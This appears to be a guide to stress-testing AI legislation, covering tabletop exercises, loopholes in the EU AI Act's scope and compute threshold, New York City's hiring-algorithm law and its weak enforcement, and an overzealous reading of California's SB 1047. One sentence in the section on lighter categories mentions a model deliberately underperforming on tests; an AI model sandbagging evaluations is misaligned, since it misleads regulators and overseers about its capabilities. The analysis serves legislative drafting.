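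Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024) report in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* that the teams had only a 30-minute presentation and about 15 minutes of questions for each product. Some of the teams' uncertainty therefore came from the short format rather than the law.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people role-play an invented crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with a government-backed AI model. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model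 that anyone could download.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Both findings would help someone drafting an incident-reporting law, but the officials were rehearsing a response and had no draft clause to test.

ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announced a conference session on wargames that test clauses, run by Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University. The organisers presented a method but no results. A drafter could adapt the RAND format fairly easily. The "firm" would make a move, the "regulator" would have to answer by citing the draft, and the firm would then adjust.

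### Ranking the findings

A good review will find more faults than the drafters have time to fix. Testers can score each one from 1 to 3 for likelihood, harm and difficulty of later repair, working separately before they compare notes. Multiplying the scores gives a rough order. Here are four findings about the licensing law:

| Finding | Likelihood | Harm | Repair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
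| Licences never expire, so firms keep those they got under weak early standards | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| A job site withdraws its free CV-writing tool | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| A lender calls its live loan scoring "research" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| An official demands a licence for a spell-checker | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The lender would rank first on likelihood and harm alone. It drops to third because, in this example, the regulator has the power to define "research" and could do so in weeks, whereas taking back permanent licences might require a new law and compensation.

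The products are crude, since a 3 is not three times as bad as a 1. An unlikely disaster that nobody could undo would score 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, the same as the lender. Any finding with a 3 for both harm and repair should therefore go to the decision-makers, however unlikely it is. The repair score should reflect how hard it is to undo the consequences as well as to fix the text. A developer can rewrite its safety framework in an afternoon but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

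### Signs of a sham

Some organisers run an exercise mainly so that somebody can say the draft was tested. They may hold it after the text is settled, choose only easy cases, or invite only people who want the same result. If the findings are all burdens on business, or all loopholes, half the roles were probably missing. A report that gives an agreement score but withholds the cases is also suspect, because easy cases can produce almost any level of agreement.

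Conflicts of interest are common and need not ruin an exercise if the organisers disclose them. One of the St. Gallen jurors sat on the board of Mercedes-Benz, which supplied the product for the final round, and the university named both.

If the sponsor of a review has neither changed a clause in response to the findings nor explained why not, the testers were probably there for show.

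## Searching a draft for loopholes

Yew and colleagues suggest that a tester who plays the regulated firm start with the moves that would save the firm the most money. Otherwise the tester can waste time on wording that wouldn't save it any. The firm first looks for a way out of the law's scope, since a firm outside the scope has no duties. If that fails, it looks for an exemption from some or all of its duties. If no exemption fits, it tries to move into a category with lighter duties.

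Under the invented licensing law for jobs, loans and homes, a lender would first ask whether its scoring software is an "AI system" that "substantially assists" a decision, and then whether the software could pass as research. The search would end there, because the law has one kind of licence and no lighter category.

### Three conditions

Testers can discard weak finds using Yew and colleagues' three conditions for avoision: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and be worth the money. A lender that hides its software from inspectors fails the first condition, because that is evasion. A lender that goes back to human loan officers fails the second, because the law was never meant to stop that. A lender that moves fifty people abroad to save a €400,000 compliance bill probably fails the third.

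The second condition is the hardest to apply, because testers have to know what the legislature wanted. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list several aims, including safety, innovation and a level playing field for companies. A move can serve one of these aims and damage another.

One of the taxonomy's historical examples has this weakness. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers could stay outside the rules by altering plants with radiation or chemicals instead, which Yew and colleagues present as a way around the law's scope. But breeders had used radiation for decades before those rules, and EU legislators deliberately exempted the older methods because of their long safety record, so this looks more like ordinary avoidance.

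### Getting outside the law

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "AI systems". The definition covers machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

A firm could try to escape this definition by having a person approve the software's output. Suppose a program recommends which job applicants to reject and an employee signs off each recommendation. The firm could argue that the system runs partly on people and has no autonomy, because it can't reject anyone by itself. The employee may change very little, since people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI. The argument also looks weak on the text, because the definition includes "recommendations", and a system that only recommends always leaves the decision to someone else.

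Human involvement may be more useful to the firm later in the Act. Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. Systems that profile people can't use this exception, which rules out most software that scores applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines cover both human involvement and the exception, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A provider still makes the initial judgment about its own product, much as employers do under New York City's hiring-algorithm law.

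Ordinary software can serve as the extra layer too. The Act's recitals exclude systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Yew and colleagues call it "reverse AI washing" when a firm adds such rules to an AI system and presents the whole thing as traditional software. For example, a lender's model might give each borrower a risk score, and a hand-written rule might then reject everyone above 70. The word "solely" counts against the lender, because the decision also depends on the model's score. A harder case is a product that uses a simple keyword search to retrieve answers from a large set that AI wrote in advance, because no AI is running when a customer uses it.

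Other moves depend on where the system runs. The Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. A firm could run its model abroad and show the output only to staff there, who would send their own decisions to Europe. In another of the taxonomy's examples, several models outside the EU tag a video by its speech, images and sound. A conventional program, also outside the EU, merges the tags into one, and only the merged tag reaches European users. A court would have to decide whether that tag is still the output of an AI system. The drafters foresaw part of this problem. Recital 22 extends the Act to output "intended to be used in the Union", expressly to prevent circumvention, but a recital only guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself.

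Moving only the servers is less likely to work. Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. A federal court refused to dismiss the case, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products, the European Commission has since made it harder to avoid the law by going through foreign countries. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then sells a product containing it inside the EU. The developer owes the duties for the model unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, which it can do with a sentence in a contract. If it has, the duties pass to the product's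 maker. The Commission also considers a model kept in-house to be on the market if the company's use of it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a tester should read them alongside the text. They are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

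### Qualifying for an exemption

The Act does not apply to AI that a firm develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. But a lender that labelled its live loan scoring "research" would struggle to show that research was the system's sole purpose, and recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even if somebody uses them for research. American courts created a similar exemption in patent law for experiments, and several defendants who tried to extend it to money-making activities lost.

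Yew and colleagues also worry about firms that do genuine research under the exemption but keep the results secret, patent them to deter rivals, or use the promise of open-ended research to keep talented people away from start-ups. It is debatable whether any of this is avoision, because the Act promotes competition in general terms but does not require exempt research to be open.

Their point about leakage is stronger. The same team often does research and product work, so a dataset it built for research can end up in a commercial model. This can happen without any plan if the firm avoids asking where its data came from. A tester looking at a research exemption should therefore check what happens when a project becomes a product, and in particular whether the law then applies to the work already done.

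Developers of open-source models are exempt from writing certain technical documents and, if based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk. The danger is "open-washing", in which a firm claims the benefits of openness but gives other developers little they can use.

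When Yew and colleagues published their taxonomy in June 2025, the Act had no definition of a free and open-source licence. The European Commission provided one the following month. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, or if it requires users to get a separate licence once they have more than a certain number of customers. Meta's Llama licences have required this above 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the open-source exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows paid advertising there.

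These tests would not catch every case in the taxonomy. A developer could publish a model under a perfect licence and still leave out the safety filters that make it usable, or design it for hardware that few others can afford.

### Dropping into a lighter category

Firms were seeking favorable legal categories for their products long before AI. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans but only 2.5% on passenger cars. Ford shipped its Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats fitted, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after they cleared customs. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that they were cargo vans, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

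Under the AI Act, a provider can influence whether its system counts as high-risk by how it describes the product, because the category depends largely on the use the provider intends. A company therefore has a reason to leave high-risk uses out of its description. It might sell "document-ranking software" and never mention CVs. If an employer then uses the software to rank job candidates, the employer has changed the intended purpose, and under Article 25 it takes over the provider's duties, even though it probably knows much less about how the software works. Microsoft has similarly argued under EU data protection law that schools, not Microsoft, were responsible for giving students information about their data.

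Customers can avoid this burden too. A customer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, so it has an incentive to adapt the system with written instructions instead of retraining it. Yew and colleagues point out that the two methods can have the same effect.

A company could also present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that is good at teaching, because education is on the high-risk list and general-purpose models carry fewer duties. This works poorly if the company sells the finished tool, since the European Commission applies the rules for both models and systems when a provider builds its own model into its own product, but better if it sells only the model and leaves a school to build the tool. Developers might also pick tests that make a model look weak, or have it deliberately underperform on them.

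### The compute threshold, worked through

The AI Act also sorts models by the compute used to train them. A developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train normally has to evaluate it, limit its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A tester can calculate how much compute a firm would have to cut to fall below this threshold.

For large language models of the common "dense" design, in which every part of the model works on every piece of text, the Commission accepts this approximation:

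training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to adjust its parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
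| B | 200 billion | 9 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| C, distilled from a larger model | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |

A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens. The developer of model B could therefore get under it by dropping the least useful 8% of its training text, and would probably lose little performance.

Model C is instead made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can sometimes perform nearly as well as the larger one. C needs only a ninth of B's compute.

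Whether C stays below the threshold depends on which compute counts. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model but includes the compute used to generate private training text, even text the developer later discards. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model writes all 10 trillion of C's tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 5.2 × 10^24. If the developer generates ten times as much text and keeps only the best tenth, the total is about 4.1 × 10^25, four times the threshold.

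The guidelines contain a possible way around this. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, because they may be unable to tell it from other public text. C's developer could publish everything the larger model wrote, train on it, and argue that the total was back to 1.2 × 10^24. A major drawback is that its rivals would get the text too. The Commission would probably object, but it would have to argue from the purpose of its list rather than the wording.

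A loophole-seeker would do better to distil somebody else's model than their own. The Commission regards a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation as one technique that makes the boundary hard to draw. A company's small copy of its own regulated model might therefore stay regulated, even though the original's training doesn't count towards the copy's total.

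Training two models separately and merging their weights is a poor way to stay under a compute threshold, because the developer has to add up the compute for both.

### Estimates and modified models

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35%, it is about 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

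The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Model A's reported 9.6 × 10^24 would satisfy this even if the true number were 1.25 × 10^25. Developers must use their best judgment and document their assumptions, so a deliberately low guess would be evasion, but it could be hard to prove that it was deliberate.

Modified models leave a larger gap. As a rough guide, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this threshold is high enough to exclude most developers who build on existing models.

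Suppose one company releases a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. Training the final model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total, which is above the threshold. But the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third test doesn't make it a provider, and the first company's model is below the threshold. On the numbers alone, nobody has to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, though, and the Commission could still hold the second company responsible if its changes significantly altered the model's capabilities or risks.

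The Commission can also designate models below 10^25. But model A's developer still benefits from stopping short, because it doesn't have to notify anyone when it reaches a particular amount of compute, and if the Commission designates the model, the extra duties begin only when the developer hears about the decision.

### Has the threshold moved?

The threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, although the article requires the Commission to amend the figure when technology makes that necessary. The amendment package the EU adopted in 2026 left the main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

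Much of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

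Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer especially advanced, but it would still not cover small models with unusually strong abilities. Developers also have more reason to stay below the threshold now, because the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

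### The 500-million-dollar test

Some American states add a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

Splitting the business into subsidiaries doesn't help in California, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates, but timing does help. A start-up that earns $480 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays out of the heavier category until January 2028, by which time it may have released several models. A company near the threshold might also delay some sales from December to January. A laboratory funded by investors could spend billions on training and never reach $500 million in revenue.

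California's revenue test gives smaller frontier developers fewer duties, but they still have some, including reporting critical safety incidents. Legislators accepted that gap to protect start-ups. A tester must decide whether they meant to protect a rich laboratory with no sales before calling the gap a fault.

### Which loopholes would survive?

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies are mostly hypotheses. When they wrote, there was little documented avoision of the AI Act and no court had interpreted the Act, so they relied on analogies, often from other countries. They also noted that courts might make some of their strategies implausible.

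The analogous cases are only partly encouraging for firms. Japan lost its whaling case, the patent defendants lost theirs, and Google could not get its case dismissed. But Japan had hunted for years before the judgment. Testers should estimate whether a firm's reading would win in court, how long the firm could rely on it, and what the firm would gain in the meantime.

The taxonomy also leaves out lobbying and the writing of technical standards, which are two ways firms can influence what the rules require. Leaving out standards is awkward because Yew and colleagues look to them to close several of the gaps they found. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), standards bodies had published only one of the Act's planned standards by October 2026, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

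Some avoidance does no harm, and some is useful. Yew and colleagues concede that exploitable loopholes can lead to innovation that benefits society. Testers can sort the loopholes they find by asking whether using each one reduces the danger as well as the firm's burden. An employer that adds a human reviewer to escape a definition, and lets that person overrule the software, has made its hiring safer. A developer that trains a smaller, less capable model to stay under the compute threshold has probably reduced the risk too.

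Model C is a problem only if it keeps the dangerous abilities of the larger model it learned from. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover Model C, but it would also cover every other dense 20-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, including the harmless ones.

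## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and its self-declared scope

New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a longer record than the AI Act. Its central weakness is that each employer decides whether the law applies to its own software, and academic researchers and state auditors have studied the effects.

### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* restricts the use of "automated employment decision tools" to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but under the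 city's rules the employer need not provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The audit mostly involves calculating what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then dividing it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so Black applicants have an "impact ratio" of 0.84. American employment lawyers usually start to worry when the ratio is below 0.8, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

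Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another example from the rules, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a "culture fit" score. An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking other discrimination laws.

### From "modify" to "overrule"

The law covers a tool only if its output is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It doesn't define "substantially", so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to define the phrase.

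Under the first draft of the rule, from September 2022, a tool substantially assisted or replaced a decision if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The second draft, from December 2022, dropped "or modify", and the final rule of April 2023 also left it out.

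Those two words could have covered a lot of ordinary hiring. Suppose a manager ranks a candidate fourth, sees a low software score and moves the candidate down to ninth. The score has clearly modified the manager's conclusion, but an employer's lawyer would deny that the score overruled it.

The test of weight is precise, but an employer can easily get around it. Suppose one employer weights the software's score at 40%, the interview at 35% and references at 25%, while another uses the same software with weights of 33%, 34% and 33%. Only the first needs an audit. An employer that weights the score and the interview at 50% each is also outside the law, because the score must count for more than "any other criterion in the set". Many managers probably never assign percentages, so whether the law applies depends on how the employer describes its own hiring practices.

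The department did widen one part of the definition. Both drafts had covered only software whose makers refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are standard steps in building a statistical model. The final rule dropped this condition. Employers could still argue that the law didn't apply because of how they used the software, but no longer because of how a vendor had built it.

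An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool doesn't have to record the decision or tell anyone. The city also keeps no central register of audits.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

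The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages. Some of what they took for notices were statements that the company did not use such tools.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a finished audit. Some employers may have posted their documents where the students didn't find them, or sent notices only by email or post. Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer's silence is a breach.

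Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 used covered tools, which can't be determined from the study. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 did, about 10% if half did, and 5% if all did.

### What employers and auditors said

Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, emailed the employers to ask whether the researchers had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. These answers may not be typical, since an employer with something to hide had little reason to reply.

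Other employers seemed unsure whether the law covered them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because sole reliance is only one of the three situations the department says the law covers.

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that line. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

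Wright and colleagues explain why a lawyer might advise this. A low ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which they put at no more than $547,500 a year. Holmes's "bad man" would make the same calculation. A job seeker can't tell from the website whether the company withheld the audit of a covered tool, which is evasion, or reduced the weight of a score to 33% to escape the law, which is avoision.

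Published audits can also be incomplete. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

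The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public postings. Nobody has ruled on whether these were breaches. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review could have caught employers that hadn't published one.

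DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The commissioner at the time had already described the underlying problem to the City Council, testifying that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints about the law.

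The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints, central tracking, and demonstrations of the tools under investigation. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under null compliance it would see little evidence even if non-compliance were common.

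Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may act without a complaint. The Comptroller's reading seems better supported by the text, since the law's sections on penalties and enforcement never mention complaints.

### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. Its first initiatives under him concerned hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By October he had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes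 the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

The law's wording is still out of date. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed no amended rule and still stated that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023. On the page, the department invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But candidates who never received a notice often won't know that a tool was used.

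New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders the city's technology department to study how hiring tools and other algorithms affect municipal employees, and it reuses the 2021 definition. The consumer department listed the three situations that count as "substantially assist" for its own rules, so the technology department may have to decide for itself what the phrase means.

### Testing the 2021 text

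An adversarial review in 2021 would have had to be quick. The council passed the bill under a "message of necessity" from the mayor, which lets members vote before they have had the final text for the usual seven days.

A tester playing an employer would start with scope and soon see that the employer could escape every duty by deciding that its software did not "substantially" assist anyone. The tester would also find that nobody checks that decision. Three mock cases, run against the 2021 law and then the 2023 rule, show what else a panel could have found.

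| Mock case | Law of 2021 | Final rule of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks CVs. A recruiter reads all of them in that order, and also considers experience and references. | Unclear. It depends on "substantially". | Covered if the ranking counts for more than anything else or overrules the recruiter. The employer says whether it does. |
| A spreadsheet adds up interviewers' marks, using weights a manager chose, and sorts the candidates. | Arguably covered. It could be "data analytics" that produces a score, and the exemption for spreadsheets applies only to those that don't support decisions. | Not covered, because the computer did not choose the inputs or their weights. |
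| Software searches a database of old CVs and picks 50 people to invite to apply. | Arguably covered. The law separately mentions "a candidate who has applied", which suggests that some candidates have not. | Not covered, because nobody has applied yet. |

In 2021, members of a panel would probably have disagreed about all three cases. The second would also have shown that an overzealous enforcer could use the law against a harmless spreadsheet. The final rule resolved the second case sensibly. It resolved the third by letting employers do the initial screening of people who may never hear about the job, and it let employers decide the first themselves.

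A tester reading the text before adoption could therefore have spotted the vague scope, the unchecked decision and the reliance on complaints from people who can't see the tool. A tester who compared the fines with the cost of a lawsuit could also have spotted the temptation to hide a bad audit. The misdirected calls and the unused workbook were failures of enforcement, and no change to the definition would have prevented them. The Dutch Table of Eleven might have given some warning of them, since it covers how likely people are to report a breach and how likely inspectors are to detect one.

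For each draft of the department's definition, the city's Law Department certified that the rule accomplished the law's purpose and was, where practicable, "narrowly drawn". The Mayor's Office of Operations certified that it was written in plain language and minimised compliance costs. Both offices made the same statements about the September and December drafts, although the definition had changed in between, and neither mentioned avoidance in any of the certificates.

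Employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups commented on both drafts. The research institute Data & Society submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* in the second round. In its summary of changes, the department attributes the narrower definition to issues raised in the comments but doesn't identify who raised them. It lists no change to who decides whether a tool is covered. Because the summary includes only changes the department made, someone may have objected to self-declared scope unsuccessfully.

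Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover the ranked CVs from the first mock case. Read literally, it would also cover the spreadsheet from the second, so a shop manager who sorted five candidates by their interview marks would need an independent auditor. Requiring employers to record why they consider a tool out of scope would give the department something to inspect without changing the definition.

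## Reading a draft as an overzealous enforcer would

New York City's consumer department made little use of the city's hiring law, but a tester also has to imagine an official who wants to use a law as often and as widely as its words allow. This official would study a draft's powers, penalties and vague phrases more closely than the exemptions that interest a loophole-seeker.

### Taking an inventory

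The tester can work through the draft in three steps:

1. List every power the draft gives to officials, every trigger that brings somebody under the rule, every residual clause (a catch-all at the end of a list) and every penalty.
2. Name the officials and litigants who could use each item, and write down what they would gain.
3. Assume that one of them reads the words as widely as possible, and ask what the target would concede to avoid a trial.

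Neil Chilson read California's SB 1047 in much this way in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), published shortly before the legislature's final votes on the bill. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. He opposed the bill and distrusted the motives of some of its sponsors, so he was keen to find flaws in it but was not a neutral judge.

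SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety protocol, hire auditors and tell the state that they had complied. Its central duty was to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model helped to create. An inventory of the final text might look like this:

| Item | What SB 1047 provided | Worst use |
|---|---|---|
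| Trigger | The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A state agency could later change the number of operations. | Lower the number to catch more developers |
| Duty | Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | Treat any accident as proof of carelessness |
| Residual clause | Critical harm included other grave harms of "comparable severity" to those listed. | Sue over a loss below the listed $500 million |
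| Power | The agency would write audit rules and issue guidance. | Bring back requirements that legislators had deleted |
| Penalty | A first violation could cost up to 10% of the price of the computing used in training. A court could also order a developer to stop. | Threaten to hold up a release unless the developer settles |

### Why an official might stretch a law

Public choice theory, a branch of political economy, assumes that officials respond to incentives like everyone else. In Chilson's account, legislators want to pass something to take credit for it, and then their part is mostly over. Enforcers want to win cases, preferably against big defendants. Defendants very often settle, but an enforcer can also win in court or get publicity from a case that will end long after they have moved to another job.

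Chilson's ambitious prosecutor is believable. California's Attorney General, who would have enforced the bill's safety duties, is elected, and Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris both went from that job to higher office. But public choice theory can also predict an official who does very little, especially at an agency with no extra money for the work, like New York's consumer department. A tester should find out how officials at the agency in question get their jobs, budgets and promotions before deciding which kind to worry about.

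Chilson draws on his experience with a federal law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording about as general as "reasonable care". He reports that the overwhelming majority of the FTC's cases under it end in settlements. These usually include a consent order, which imposes conditions on the company, typically for twenty years. He thought SB 1047 resembled a consent order for a whole industry, with similar audits, reports and written procedures. Chilson acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because the FTC imposes an order only after accusing a particular company of breaking the law.

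Chilson's main precedent is Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles through a researcher who broke Facebook's terms by passing it on. Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could accuse it of a wide range of procedural failures. Chilson thinks Facebook paid because of the public uproar, since he knows of no evidence that any user was injured. But two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient. People who disagree about a privacy law's purpose will also disagree about whether its enforcer was overzealous, so testers need to write down a draft's purpose before they start.

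### The $400 million update

Chilson sets his first scenario in 2030. A security company sends a faulty update to millions of computers in California, and they can no longer start up. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. The company had checked the update for errors with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on a large developer's AI model. The scenario closely resembles the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, except that it involves an AI model.

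The prosecutor has three possible targets. The security company did not develop the model, so SB 1047 is hard to apply to it. The subcontractor may have adapted the model, but it has little money. The developer is rich and famous, but it was the least involved in the update.

The prosecutor starts with the documents the developer has already filed and looks for a missed step. In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff must state a plausible claim before demanding the defendant's internal documents. Under SB 1047, the state would have had some of those documents from the start.

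If the filings are in order, the prosecutor has to show a critical harm, but $400 million is below the bill's $500 million threshold. The prosecutor would therefore argue under the residual clause that $400 million is of "comparable severity" to $500 million. The bill excluded harm caused by a model together with other software if the model had not materially contributed, but the prosecutor would reply that the model contributed by missing the error. Finally, the prosecutor would present the damage itself as the best evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

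The argument about severity is weak. The $500 million figure applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and to acts by a poorly supervised AI that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. Courts often read a catch-all clause as covering only things similar to the items listed before it. A judge could well decide that a botched update does not resemble a cyberattack, even if the dollar amounts are close.

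Chilson's prosecutor had a better argument. The duty concerned the *risk* of critical harm, and the final text allowed a penalty for a violation that damaged property, even if the damage was not critical. The prosecutor could argue that a model that misses a $400 million fault might just as easily miss a $600 million one. That argument doesn't rely on the residual clause, so deleting "comparable severity" would not have prevented this case.

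### What the developer would pay to avoid a trial

A weak case can still be worth settling. Suppose the computing used to train the model cost $200 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is $20 million. The developer's lawyers put the chance of losing at 15%, and expect a trial to cost $12 million in fees and staff time. Ignoring any damages, the expected cost of fighting is:

0.15 × $20 million + $12 million = $15 million

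The developer would save money by settling for anything less than the expected cost of going to trial, even though it has an 85% chance of winning. If better drafting cut the chance of losing to 5%, the expected cost would only fall to $13 million, because most of it is the cost of the trial itself.

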